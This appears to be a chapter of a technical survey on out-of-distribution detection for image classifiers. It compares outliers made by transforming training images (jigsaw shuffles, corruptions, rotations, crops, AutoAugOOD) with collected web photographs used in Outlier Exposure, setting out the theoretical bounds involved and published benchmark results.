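Sinha and colleagues state that negative data augmentation relies on transformed images that the real data distribution could never produce. They prove that, if this condition holds, adding these images as fakes leaves the ideal generator unchanged, given unlimited data and sufficiently flexible networks.

Random noise usually meets this condition, but they expect it to teach the network little. They recommend outliers that are close to real images but not among them. They made jigsaw images by cutting a photograph into four and rearranging the pieces. A jigsaw image of a dog keeps the fur and edges but loses the overall shape, so the network should have to learn how the parts fit together to distinguish it from a real image.

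When Sinha and colleagues used the discriminator as an outlier detector for CIFAR-10, training on jigsaw images raised its average AUROC across five test sets from 57 to 63, still not far above the 50 expected by chance. The largest gains were on scenes (from 35 to 58) and small photographs of other objects (from 40 to 62), while AUROC on house numbers fell from 75 to 61.

*A Novel Data Augmentation Technique for Out-of-Distribution Sample Detection using Compounded Corruptions* (Hebbalaguppe, Ghosal and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to make outliers for training an ordinary classifier. The method replaces a rectangle in an image from one class with the rectangle at the same position in an image from another class, such as part of a dog in a picture of a cat. It then applies a random corruption, such as noise, blur, fog or heavy compression, at one of five strengths. The classifier learns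 to put the resulting images in an extra "outlier" class, and the probability of that class is the detection score.

Random augmentation is meant to place training outliers both between the known classes and close around each one. Mixing examples from two classes fills the gaps between them, and corruption spreads the examples further. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues argue that this tightens the network's boundary around the known classes.

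With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the full method detected 98.4% of outliers at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. Corruption alone detected 98.0%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. Other augmentations did much worse as the extra class. CutMix, which also mixes patches from two images, detected 83.2%, and random erasing detected 41.9%. The full method had a clearer advantage on a single set of cropped photographs with a different network, where it detected 98.3%, compared with 95.5% for corruption alone and 93.7% for mixing alone.

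### Fitting the transformations to the dataset

Mirzaei and colleagues' method, AutoAugOOD, chooses transformations automatically. A network already trained on other images extracts features from each normal image and from a transformed copy of it. The method reduces each image's features to a single number and compares the distribution of these numbers before and after the transformation. It gives more weight to transformations that change the distribution more. During training, it selects transformations at random, favouring those with higher weights, and applies them one after another to make each outlier.

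The researchers then replaced AutoAugOOD with fixed transformations and left the rest of their detector unchanged. CutPaste copies a patch of an image to another place, and mixup blends two images. These are the AUROCs:

| Source of training outliers | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Industrial defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7 | 91.4 | 59.4 |
| Rotation | 98.5 | 87.9 | 64.3 |
| CutPaste | 98.6 | 83.9 | 95.0 |
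| Mixup | 94.1 | 93.6 | 69.8 |
| AutoAugOOD | 99.0 | 96.9 | 95.9 |

No fixed transformation was best everywhere. CutPaste was nearly as good as AutoAugOOD on defects, which often affect a small part of an object, but on CIFAR-10 it gave worse detection than using no outliers.

Rotation also lowered the CIFAR-10 score of Mirzaei and colleagues' detector, although it worked best for CSI on the same dataset. CSI keeps the four orientations separate and compares an image with training images in the same orientation, while Mirzaei and colleagues' detector puts all the transformed images into one outlier class. How well a transformation works may therefore depend on the training method as well as on the images.

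AutoAugOOD measures how far a transformation moves the normal images, not how closely the results resemble real outliers. Mirzaei and colleagues' theoretical analysis favours outliers close to the normal data. They reconcile this with AutoAugOOD's weighting of transformations by assuming that none of the candidates damages the images too much.

### The argument for replacing collected outliers

The case for using augmentation instead of auxiliary outliers rests on three premises:

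- The training data are always at hand.
- Strong transformations move images out of the ID distribution.
- A boundary that separates normal images from transformed ones will also exclude real outliers.

The training data are always available, but choosing how to transform them can require other data. AutoAugOOD uses a network trained on a separate image collection. Another method, described below, tunes its transformation on a set of images that includes real anomalies. CSI's OOD-ness rule needs neither, although its rankings are rough.

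Strong transformations can move images out of the ID distribution, but rotated bottles and textures stay in it, and so do weakly cropped images. A crop that keeps 90% of a dog photograph still shows a dog, while one that keeps 8% may show only fur. Crops are also valuable as label-preserving augmentations. When Tack and colleagues removed them from SimCLR, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.9 to 55.7. Labeling every random crop as an outlier would work against that benefit.

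An augmented image can also leave the training distribution and keep its class. In *ReSmooth*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on unaltered photographs and then measured its loss on heavily augmented ones. They treated images with unusually high losses as OOD, but found that many of them still clearly showed their original class. They trained on these images with softened labels rather than discarding them or labelling them as outliers. A softened label gives most of the probability to the original class and spreads the rest evenly. This improved classification on several benchmarks, even with jigsaw images and large rotations, which CSI and negative data augmentation use to make outliers.

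A sideways dog, like the blurred dog in the first section, shows only a covariate shift, so training a detector to reject it risks false alarms. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues, for example, tested their CIFAR-100 detector on images they describe as having the same labels but a different distribution. It flagged 60% of them, compared with 46% for the next best method. They count the higher rate as an improvement, but under the definition most benchmarks use, every flagged image would be a false alarm.

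**A boundary trained against transformed images can miss more real outliers when the transformed images are too far from normal ones.** Mirzaei and colleagues analyse a simple model in which this happens. Suppose the features of normal images form a round cloud centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and real outliers form an identical cloud centred 2 units away. If the transformed images are in the same place as the real outliers, the best boundary is halfway, at 1, and the detector misses about 16% of real outliers. If the transformed images are in the same direction but 4 units from zero, the boundary moves to 2 and the detector misses half of the real outliers.

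A lower threshold would fix that case, but no threshold helps if the transformed images and the real outliers differ from normal images in perpendicular directions. The detector then scores images along a direction in which real outliers and normal images look the same.

A network can also recognize transformed images by the traces the transformation leaves. Jigsaw images have straight seams where the pieces meet, so a network can identify them by the seams without learning the shape of a dog. Hendrycks and colleagues warned about the same kind of shortcut with artificial noise.

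There is only indirect evidence that such traces can be strong enough to matter. Tack and colleagues found that two popular test sets, made by shrinking larger photographs to the size of CIFAR-10 images, contained noise from faulty resizing. A score based only on the differences between neighbouring pixels, with no neural network, detected the two sets with AUROCs of 95.7 and 90.5. After they resized the photographs correctly, the same score fell to 44.1 and 52.8, close to chance.

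The finding also weakens the results for compounded corruptions, because those results are averaged over test sets that include resized photographs of this kind. A classifier trained to reject noisy and compressed images may detect the resizing noise instead of the unfamiliar objects.

### Resemblance to the real anomalies

Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022), in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, tested whether training outliers need to resemble real ones. They ran three kinds of detector on 420 anomaly detection tasks. In 60 of these, they made the test anomalies with a known transformation, so they could check whether the training transformation matched it. The other 360 used real images of other classes as anomalies.

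In one example where the test anomalies were flipped images, a detector trained on flipped images reached an AUROC of 98, while one trained on images with a blanked patch reached 67. In another, the anomalies had a blanked patch, and the researchers compared detectors trained with 13 different transformations to one trained without any. Only the three transformations that alter a small part of the image improved detection, and most of the others made it significantly worse.

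Earlier results that Yoo and colleagues cite follow the same pattern. Rotation and other geometric changes work better than pixel-level changes for detecting new classes, such as birds among aeroplanes. For small defects in manufactured objects, cutting and pasting patches gave an average AUROC of 90.9, compared with 73.1 for rotation.

Average detection can also improve while particular anomalies become harder to detect. With aeroplanes as the normal class, training on rotated aeroplanes improved average detection. It made birds, frogs and deer easier to detect but cars and trucks harder, even though a detector trained without rotated images had detected cars and trucks relatively easily.

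If resemblance matters this much, adjusting a transformation to match the real anomalies should help. Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2023), in *End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, developed a method that does this, using a set of unlabelled images that contains both normal and anomalous examples. It alternates between two steps:

1. Train the detector to separate normal images from transformed ones.
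2. Adjust the transformation so that the normal and transformed images, taken together, look more like the unlabelled set to the detector.

The normal images in the two sets already match, so the adjustment mostly moves the transformed images towards the real anomalies. For defects, the transformation darkens a patch of adjustable size and shape. For new classes, it rotates the image by an adjustable angle.

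The researchers made 25 kinds of artificial defect with the same patch transformation. The method approximately recovered the size and shape of the patches, and the detector reached a perfect AUROC on all 25. The researchers then tested the method on 41 tasks with real anomalies. In 18 of these, the normal images showed one digit from photographs of house numbers and the anomalies showed another. The tuned method had the best AUROC in 16 of the 18, ahead of rotation by random angles and two detectors that use no augmentation.

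The results were less consistent on the other 23 tasks, which involved defects in cables, carpets, grids and tiles. The tuned method was best in nine. Its overall advantage over the same kind of patch with settings redrawn at random throughout training was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). These are four of the results:

| Defect | AUROC, tuned patch | AUROC, randomly redrawn patch |
|---|---|---|
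| Thread on a grid | 97.3 | 61.1 |
| Wrong colour on a carpet | 93.8 | 63.9 |
| Oil on a tile | 55.4 | 83.7 |
| Metal on a carpet | 7.6 | 47.4 |

Yoo and colleagues explain that the method fails on oil because oil stains are brighter than the tile, and the transformation can only darken a patch. No setting can imitate the stains, since tuning only adjusts the kinds of change a transformation can already make. The result for metal on carpets is far below chance, meaning that the detector usually ranked contaminated carpets as more normal than clean ones.

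*TSA on AutoPilot*, by Deforce, Lee and colleagues, reports that detectors for anomalies in time series, such as sensor readings, are also sensitive to the choice of augmentation. *What Makes a Good Data Augmentation for Few-Shot Unsupervised Image Anomaly Detection?* reports that the choice made no significant difference to industrial detectors, but those detectors had very few training images, and the augmentations did not stand for anomalies.

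The same requirement applies to collected outliers. Yoo and colleagues (2022) note that tests of Outlier Exposure have used different auxiliary data for different tasks, such as 80 Million Tiny Images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-22K for ImageNet. In both cases, the ID dataset came from the larger auxiliary collection. A developer with an unusual kind of image may have no such collection, and when the anomalies are unknown, choosing a collection that resembles them is as hard as choosing a transformation.

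## What coverage requires, in theory and in measurement

A set of training outliers is a tiny sample of everything a classifier might wrongly accept. How well the set works could depend on how widely its examples are spread, how many there are, how many categories they cover, or how close they are to the known classes.

### Why volume is the wrong measure

The following illustration is the author's own. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 3,072 in total, so every possible image of this size is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space.

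Suppose a program randomly crops and rotates a photograph of a dog using four settings: the crop's horizontal position, its vertical position, its size, and the angle of rotation. Gradually changing one setting traces a curve through the space, and changing two traces a surface. Changing all four produces a set of at most four dimensions. A training set of 50,000 photographs gives 50,000 of these sets, which together fill none of the space's volume, just as 50,000 infinitely thin sheets of paper would fill none of a room.

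Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount to each pixel value, so it varies in all 3,072 dimensions and covers far more volume than cropping and rotation do. But weak noise only makes a photograph of a dog grainy, strong noise reduces it to static, and no amount of noise turns it into a photograph of a fox. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a photograph of a fox typically differs from the dog's by 0.25 at each value, the two images are 0.25 × √3,072, or about 14 units, apart. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves the dog image about 5.5 units, but that movement is spread over every direction, with only about 0.1 of a unit along the line to the fox image.

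A collection of real photographs does worst on this measure, because it is a set of separate points and so has dimension zero. Yet real photographs greatly improved detection in the 2018 Outlier Exposure experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues. When they used noisy copies of the training images as outliers instead, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before.

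Useful coverage means putting weight on inputs the classifier might plausibly receive, and has little to do with volume. Which inputs are plausible depends on where the classifier is used. They include static if the camera can fail, and sideways images of dogs if people hold their phones sideways.

### A bound that rewards new kinds of outlier

Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, derived a limit on how often a detector trained with auxiliary outliers can be wrong. They treat detection as a yes-or-no decision and define the error as the probability of a wrong one. During training the detector sees a mixture of ID data and auxiliary outliers. In use it meets a mixture of ID data and OOD inputs of every kind. The proof needs two main assumptions:

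- The auxiliary outliers are all truly OOD, and they represent only part of the range of OOD inputs.
- The network is flexible enough for a single detector to do as well as possible on the training mixture and on the remaining OOD inputs at once.

Then, for any δ between 0 and 1, this inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

error in use ≤ training error + reducible error + shift error + complexity + √(ln(1/δ) / 2M) + β

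The training error is the share of training examples the detector gets wrong. The reducible error reflects how far the detector is from an ideal one for the training mixture, and it shrinks towards zero as training succeeds. Complexity is a penalty for the network's flexibility, and M is the total number of ID and auxiliary training examples. β is four times the lowest error any detector of this type could achieve in use.

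The shift error is the part that depends on coverage. Many detectors may do equally well on the training mixture, and the shift error is how often the worst of them disagrees with an ideal detector in use. More training cannot remove this error, because nothing in the training data separates these detectors.

Suppose the auxiliary outliers for the cat-and-dog classifier are buildings and bicycles, and 10% of the inputs in use are foxes, with the rest cats, dogs, buildings and bicycles. Two detectors are perfect on the training mixture, but one rejects foxes and the other accepts them, so the shift error is 10%. Adding foxes to the auxiliary set rules out the detector that accepts them and brings the shift error to zero. Another 50,000 bicycles would reduce the square-root term but leave the shift error at 10%. The square-root term is already small. With δ = 0.05, it is about 0.4 percentage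 points for 100,000 training examples and 0.1 for a million.

A second theorem compares an auxiliary set with the same set after at least one new semantic class is added. The larger set's upper bound on error is never higher, because the new class can only reduce the number of detectors that look equally good in training. The theorem compares only the bounds, so a classifier trained on the larger set could still do worse in practice.

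The bound is also very conservative. A sufficiently flexible network could reject every building and bicycle and accept everything else, so the shift error can be as large as the share of inputs whose kind was missing from training. The bound then guarantees nothing about new kinds of outlier. Real classifiers do better. The house-number classifier in the 2018 experiments got better at detecting emojis after training on ordinary photographs, which the theorem does not explain.

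Neither theorem shows that collected photographs cover more than transformed training images. The second theorem applies only when one set contains the other, and neither of these sources contains the other. It also measures variety by semantic class, so a thousand rotated copies of one bicycle count for no more than the original. A lightly cropped photograph of a dog, labelled as an outlier, breaks the first assumption because it still shows a dog. Yao and colleagues extend the result to blends of two auxiliary outliers, used in their diverseMix method, by assuming that a blend of images from two classes belongs to neither class.

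### Outliers that surround the known data

Under that bound, any new kind of outlier can help, wherever it lies. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) analysed a simpler model in which an outlier's usefulness depends on its position.

In this model, the ID inputs form a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, with centre μ and standard deviation σ in every direction. When d is large, nearly all of the cloud lies at a distance of about σ√d from the centre. The detector is a ball that accepts every input inside it and flags every input outside. The test outliers can be anything that rarely comes within σ√d + σγ of the centre, where γ sets the width of the gap between ID and OOD inputs. (The full analysis widens the gap slightly to allow for an adversary who makes small changes to the outliers.)

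The ball separates the two groups if its centre is within about σγ of μ. A developer who has only ID examples can use their average as the centre. The average of n examples typically misses μ by about σ√(d/n), so the developer needs roughly d/γ² examples.

Now suppose the developer also has auxiliary outliers on a sphere just outside the cloud, with some on every side. The method then has three steps:

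1. Average the ID examples to get a rough centre, and estimate the radius of the ball from their spread.
2. Search near the rough centre for the position at which a ball of a chosen size contains the fewest outliers.
3. Use that position as the detector's centre.

An off-centre ball extends past the sphere on one side, and the outliers it contains there show the error. The rough centre now only has to be within σγ² of μ, which takes about d/γ⁴ ID examples. If d is 10,000 and γ² is 10, the requirement falls from about 1,000 labelled examples to about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

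Saving ID examples this way can require a great many outliers. In general, the number that Chen and colleagues can prove sufficient grows exponentially with γ⁴. If the outliers are spread evenly over the sphere, a simpler method needs only about d/(ν²γ²), where ν is the share of the auxiliary data that lies on the sphere. With the same d and γ and a ν of 10%, this method needs about 100,000 outliers to save 900 ID examples. That is worthwhile if labelling is expensive and unlabelled outliers are almost free.

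The rest of the auxiliary data is useless or harmful in this model. Distant outliers fall outside the ball whether or not its centre is right, so they don't help locate the centre. Stray ID examples are worse, because the correct ball contains them and the search counts each one as a mistake. Chen and colleagues deal with both by outlier mining, which here means keeping only auxiliary examples whose distance from the rough centre falls within a chosen range.

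They used the same idea on real images. In the CIFAR experiments, they drew 400,000 web images before each pass through the training data, ranked them from hardest to easiest for the current detector, and trained on 100,000 consecutive images from the ranking. They also made small adversarial changes to half of the outliers in each batch. The table gives the percentage of unaltered test outliers missed at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images:

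| Starting point in the ranking | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest image | 0.07 | 2.24 | 44.38 |
| After the hardest 12.5% | 1.30 | 1.69 | 26.91 |
| After the hardest 25% | 1.36 | 2.34 | 32.43 |
| After the hardest 50% | 2.11 | 4.03 | 32.30 |
| After the hardest 75% | 2.91 | 5.35 | 38.56 |

The hardest outliers worked best for house numbers, but skipping the hardest eighth worked better for both CIFAR datasets. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to near-duplicates of CIFAR photographs among the web images. These near-duplicates correspond to the stray ID examples in their model.

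Distant outliers may still be useful for training a neural network, even though the easiest outliers did badly in all three cases compared with the best choice. The ball rejects distant inputs because of its shape, but Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU classifier can become more confident as an input moves further away. Hendrycks and colleagues found some evidence that distant outliers matter when they gave difficult outliers more weight during training. Detection improved on the hardest test outliers but became slightly worse on images such as random noise.

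The model also gives a reason to doubt that augmentation could provide the same benefit. The outliers on the sphere are centred on the true μ, so they carry information that a small set of ID examples lacks. Outliers made by adding noise to those examples would be centred on the examples' own average and would repeat its error in estimating μ. A transformation adds information only if it reflects outside knowledge, such as the fact that a photograph of a dog no longer shows a normal dog once its pieces are shuffled. Chen and colleagues' theorem does not cover such outliers, and real photographs do not form the round cloud that the model assumes.

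### Testing variety and number separately

The 2018 Outlier Exposure paper reports its test of variety in AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. If a test has 100 OOD and 500 ID images and the detector flags 90 of the OOD images and 30 of the ID ones, its recall is 90% and its precision is 90/120, or 75%. AUPR summarises precision over all levels of recall. Unlike AUROC, it depends on how common outliers are. Hendrycks and colleagues used one OOD image for every five ID images, so random guessing would score about 17%.

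They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with outliers from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes:

| CIFAR-100 classes used as outliers | Average AUPR |
|---|---|
| 10 | 78.5% |
| 30 | 85.1% |
| 50 | 85.3% |

Going from 10 classes to 30 added 6.6 points, and the next 20 classes added only 0.2. Adding classes beyond 50 made almost no difference. In the main experiments, a CIFAR-10 classifier scored 59.2% without outliers and 90.5% with varied web images. Those figures are only a rough guide, because CIFAR-100 is also one of the usual test sets for CIFAR-10, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether they left it out of the class-count test.

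The number of outlier images may have grown along with the number of classes, from 5,000 to 25,000 if the researchers used all 500 training images per class in CIFAR-100. Two other results suggest that the number of images was not the main cause. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outliers came from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images but only ten classes. In another test, 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, less than a thousandth of the collection, worked nearly as well as the much larger samples in the main experiments.

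Yao and colleagues varied the number of auxiliary images and the number of classes separately. Their ID data was CIFAR-100, and their auxiliary data was about 1.3 million small ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They first kept all the classes and cut the number of images in stages to 10% of the original, and detection stayed fairly stable. They then held the number of images at about 128,000 and cut the number of classes in stages from 1,000 to 100, and detection became significantly worse for every method they tested. This is stronger evidence for variety than the 2018 test, although it covers only large outlier sets, all with more than 100,000 images.

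Yao and colleagues also varied the appearance of the auxiliary outliers without changing their subjects. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, their detector missed 16.3% of test outliers at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. Adding Gaussian noise to half of the auxiliary images raised the miss rate to 19.9%, and blanking a patch in half of them raised it to 19.1%. Both changes also hurt detection with CIFAR-10. For random colour changes, the paper reports 24.4% in one place and 14.5% in another, so their effect is unclear. The results for noise and blanked patches fit the view that new subjects matter more than new appearances, at least when the test outliers are mostly new subjects.

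### When a few outliers are enough

A small number of outlier images can be enough, which is surprising if useful coverage requires many kinds of outlier. On the 30 ImageNet classes, each taken as normal in turn, the plain classifier of Liznerski and colleagues needed only about 256 random outliers to pass the previous best average AUROC, CSI's 91.6. An earlier version of the work, *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2021), reported that 64 were enough, but the previous best was then only 85.7.

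A small set of outliers can still be varied. The auxiliary collection had roughly 21,000 classes after the researchers removed those that overlapped with the benchmark, so 256 random images would mostly come from different classes. To that extent, the result agrees with the tests of variety.

Another experiment is harder to reconcile with them. Liznerski and colleagues took one CIFAR-10 class as normal and drew outliers from just one CIFAR-100 class. Detection improved as they added outlier classes, but a single class worked fairly well. A network trained to tell cars from beavers was competitive at detecting images that are not cars, even though the test contained no beavers. They concluded that variety matters less than one might expect, provided there are enough images.

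They then reduced the outlier set to one image. On ten of the ImageNet classes, the best single outlier gave an average AUROC of 79.3 with their distance-based model and 75.5 with the plain classifier. The researchers found these images with an evolutionary search for the highest score on the test set itself, run separately for each normal class. A developer who cannot see the test outliers cannot run that search, and so should not expect to match these scores. With the distance-based model, the best single image worked about as well as 32 random ones. The worst images harmed detection, lowering the plain classifier's average on the same ten classes to 26.3, far below chance. Even the best score is well below the 91.6 that CSI averaged over all 30 classes without any real outliers.

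The worst single outliers often had colours similar to those of the normal images. This need not contradict Chen and colleagues, whose model favours outliers close to the known data, because their result requires outliers on every side. A single outlier near the boundary marks only one side and can tilt the boundary in a bad direction.

Learned features may explain how so few images can help so much. The 256 images cover almost none of the space of raw pixel values, but a neural network draws its boundary using features it computes from the pixels, such as edges, textures and shapes. Because it applies the same filters at every position in the image, a single photograph of a street supplies many examples of surfaces and outlines that dogs lack. If the network learns to treat dog-like fur and faces as signs of a normal image, it may reject a ship without having seen one.

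Ruff and colleagues suggest that each outlier is informative at several scales, from fine texture to overall layout. They tested this by blurring 64 training outliers to remove fine detail. Detection fell quickly on ImageNet, even with slight blurring, and also fell on CIFAR-10. But the normal training images stayed sharp, so the network may have learned to identify outliers by their blur instead of by what the images show.

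In a later test, Liznerski and colleagues avoided this problem by blurring all of the images in both training and testing. The best single outlier then worked almost as well as before. On CIFAR-10, the distance-based model scored 77.5, compared with 77.7 on sharp images, and the plain classifier scored 68.5, compared with 69.9. The two tests used different numbers of outliers, selected in different ways, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, the second test suggests that much of the drop in the first came from the mismatch between blurred outliers and sharp normal images rather than from the loss of fine detail.

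Random augmentation also affects these results. Ruff and colleagues point out that it adds some variety even when the outlier set contains a single image. In their experiments, they repeated a small outlier set to fill each batch of 128, and the network saw differently transformed versions of the same few photographs.

A small number of outliers was enough mainly when the normal images were all alike. Liznerski and colleagues also tested the reverse setup, in which one class was the anomaly and all the others were normal. Strong detection then took more outliers, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If only dogs are normal, the network can detect a bicycle by its wheels. If cars and trucks are normal too, wheels no longer help, and the network has to learn what separates a bicycle from each of these classes. It also needs outliers to learn that the gaps between the normal classes are not normal.

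An ordinary classifier with 10 or 100 classes is closer to this harder case, although its class labels give it information that these detectors did not have. This may be why variety in the outliers mattered so much for the CIFAR classifiers of Hendrycks and Yao and their colleagues, while a detector for cars could work adequately with images of beavers as its outliers.

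## Experiments that replace one source with the other

The most direct way to compare collected outliers with transformed training images is to train the same detector twice, changing only the outliers. Most published comparisons also change the loss, the network or the detection score, any of which can affect the result as much as the outliers do.

### Random crops against web photographs

Shin and Chung (2024) came close to this ideal in *Representation Norm Amplification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tail Learning*. They used a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, in which the largest class has 100 times as many training images as the smallest. Long-tailed data make detection harder because a classifier tends to be unsure about rare classes as well as outliers.

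Their detector uses the length of an image's embedding as its score and treats a short embedding as a sign of an outlier. To lengthen the embeddings of ID images, training adds a term to the classification loss:

0.5 × average over ID images of [−ln(1 + length)]

Here the length is that of the embedding after it has passed through a small extra network.

The outliers have no loss term of their own. They affect the network only through its batch normalisation layers, which keep a running mean and variance for each feature:

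1. The layer updates each feature's running mean using ID images and outliers together.
2. It subtracts that mean from the feature's value and rescales the result.
3. A ReLU unit then sets negative values to zero.

Suppose a feature averages 3 on ID images and 1 on outliers. With equal numbers of each, the running mean is 2. If we ignore the rescaling, subtracting this mean turns a typical ID value into 1 and a typical outlier value into −1, which the ReLU then sets to 0. Outliers therefore end up with many zeros and a short embedding. In the trained network, about 66% of the features in the last such layer were active on CIFAR-10 images, but only 4% on house numbers.

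The auxiliary outliers were 300,000 random web photographs. In one experiment, Shin and Chung replaced them with random crops covering 5% to 25% of a training image. These are the results, with AUROC averaged over six test sets:

| Training method and score | Outliers | AUROC | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, MSP | None | 72.68 | 72.65% |
| Norm amplification, embedding length | None | 75.57 | 79.32% |
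| Norm amplification, embedding length | Random crops | 83.57 | 78.13% |
| Norm amplification, embedding length | Web photographs | 92.90 | 78.73% |

The method raised AUROC over the MSP baseline by 2.89 points without outliers, 10.89 with crops and 20.22 with web photographs. Because the baseline also uses a different loss and score, the same method without outliers is a fairer comparison. Against that version, crops added 8.00 points and photographs added 17.33, so crops gave a little under half the gain that photographs did.

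Even the largest of these crops, a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image, is only 16 × 16 pixels. Shin and Chung tried no other augmentation in this test. They think augmented images could replace auxiliary outliers in their method, although the crops did not match the photographs.

The result may not carry over to OE, where every outlier contributes to the gradient. Training on a crop of a dog's ear as an outlier would push the network towards uniform probabilities, while training on the whole photograph would push it towards "dog". The network might learn more from this than from a shift in running averages, or it might become worse at classification.

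In another experiment, Shin and Chung kept the web photographs but added a loss term that directly shortened the outliers' embeddings. AUROC fell from 92.90 to 84.03, nearly as low as with crops, so the training method mattered almost as much as the choice of outliers.

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) made a similar replacement in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, but to explain an existing detector rather than to train one. Their method explains the detector's decisions using concepts such as "furry dog skin", which it finds with the help of auxiliary outliers. They measured how much of the detector's above-chance AUROC remained when it worked from the concepts alone. With scenes as the test outliers, 94.3% remained when the auxiliary images were ordinary photographs and 94.0% when they were augmented versions of the training images. With textures, the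 shares were 93.6% and 92.7%. The augmented images were therefore nearly as good for explaining the detector.

### Other outliers in Outlier Exposure

In the unsuccessful noise experiment described in the previous section, Hendrycks and colleagues tested an augmentation with the OE loss itself but reported no score.

They also tested images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator and discriminator trained against each other. In this method, which other researchers had developed, the GAN trains alongside the classifier and produces images near the classifier's decision boundary. The classifier learns to be unconfident on them. Hendrycks and colleagues then fine-tuned the resulting classifier with OE, using real images:

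| ID data | Measure | No outliers | GAN images | GAN images, then OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1 | 89.6 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 (false alarms) | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2 | 69.3 | 77.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 (false alarms) | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the GAN images raised AUROC slightly but increased false alarms at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers. Real images improved both measures substantially.

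This experiment adds real images to a GAN-trained classifier, so it does not strictly replace one source with the other. OE without a GAN reached an AUROC of 97.8 in the main CIFAR-10 experiment, which suggests that the GAN contributed little to the 97.2. Hendrycks and colleagues also used the GAN method's default settings, whereas its developers had tuned a new network for each test set using outliers from that set. The default settings are more realistic when the outliers are unknown, but they may not give the GAN's best performance. Unlike random transformations, a GAN learns what to produce, so its failure is weak evidence about how well they would work.

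Real outliers can be poor training data too. *Towards Trustworthy Dataset Distillation* (2023) applied OE to classifiers trained on heavily compressed datasets, with only ten images per class. Random noise and single specific datasets, such as house numbers, both brought very little improvement. The paper therefore calls a curated collection, such as the 300,000 web photographs, essential for OE. The house-number images are also real, so realism alone cannot explain the difference. Variety is a more likely explanation, consistent with the class-count experiments in the previous section.

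To avoid needing such a collection, the same paper proposes making outliers from the training images by shuffling patches or inverting some of the colour channels, as long as the corruption changes the image's meaning.

Generated images can also work better than real ones. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) compared three sets of outliers for OE: house numbers, CIFAR-100 photographs, and images generated to lie close to the known classes (near-OOD). All three improved detection over using no outliers, with the generated images helping most and the house numbers least. The generated images' advantage may come from their closeness to the known classes rather than from being artificial.

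*Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) reports a more recent comparison, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. One classifier trained with 100,000 outliers from a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise. Another trained with the 300,000 web photographs under the same configuration:

| Outliers | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 generated images | 90.15 | 40.31% |
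| 300,000 web photographs | 91.34 | 54.32% |

The generated images gave a much better FPR95 but a slightly worse AUROC. A developer who needed to operate near the 95% threshold would therefore prefer them.

This comparison is weak evidence for doing without real data, because diffusion models that can produce such varied images are usually trained on very large collections of real ones. The developer avoids assembling a set of outliers but still benefits from the photographs that someone else collected to train the generator.

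### Photographs, rotations and shuffles in one detector

*Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection by Self-Distillation and Negative Sampling* (Rafiee, Gholamipoorfard and colleagues, 2022) compares more sources within a single method, trained on CIFAR-10 without its labels.

Their method is based on DINO, which trains two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher. Each network takes a differently transformed version of the same photograph and outputs probabilities over 4,096 "soft classes", which are groupings formed during training without labels. The student learns to match the teacher's output, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

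Rafiee and colleagues added a second loss term that trains the student to give every soft class equal probability on an outlier, the same target as in OE. Their detector scores a new image by the cosine similarity between its features and those of every training image. Close matches get much more weight, so a training image with a similarity of 0.9 counts about 12 times as much as one with a similarity of 0.8.

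They tested the detector on eight datasets. One of these, STL10, shares seven of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so most of its images would count as ID under the definition most benchmarks use. The last column therefore recalculates the average without it:

| Training outliers | Average AUROC, all eight test sets | Average AUROC without STL10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.47 | 92.75 |
| ImageNet | 91.66 | 93.66 |
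| Tiny Images | 93.34 | 96.38 |
| CIFAR-10, rotated | 91.96 | 95.23 |
| ImageNet, rotated by 90°, 180° or 270° | 94.29 | 96.72 |
| Tiny Images, rotated by 90°, 180° or 270° | 94.89 | 96.81 |
| ImageNet, rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° | 90.09 | 92.62 |
| ImageNet, 16 patches shuffled | 89.59 | 92.50 |
| ImageNet, 4 patches shuffled | 87.54 | 90.21 |
| ImageNet, all pixels shuffled | 88.87 | 91.78 |

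Whether real outliers beat rotated training images depended on which collection the real outliers came from. Rotated training images did about as well as unaltered ImageNet photographs over all eight test sets, and 1.6 points better when STL10 was left out of the tests. They did worse than unaltered images from Tiny Images, by 1.4 points with STL10 and 1.2 points without it.

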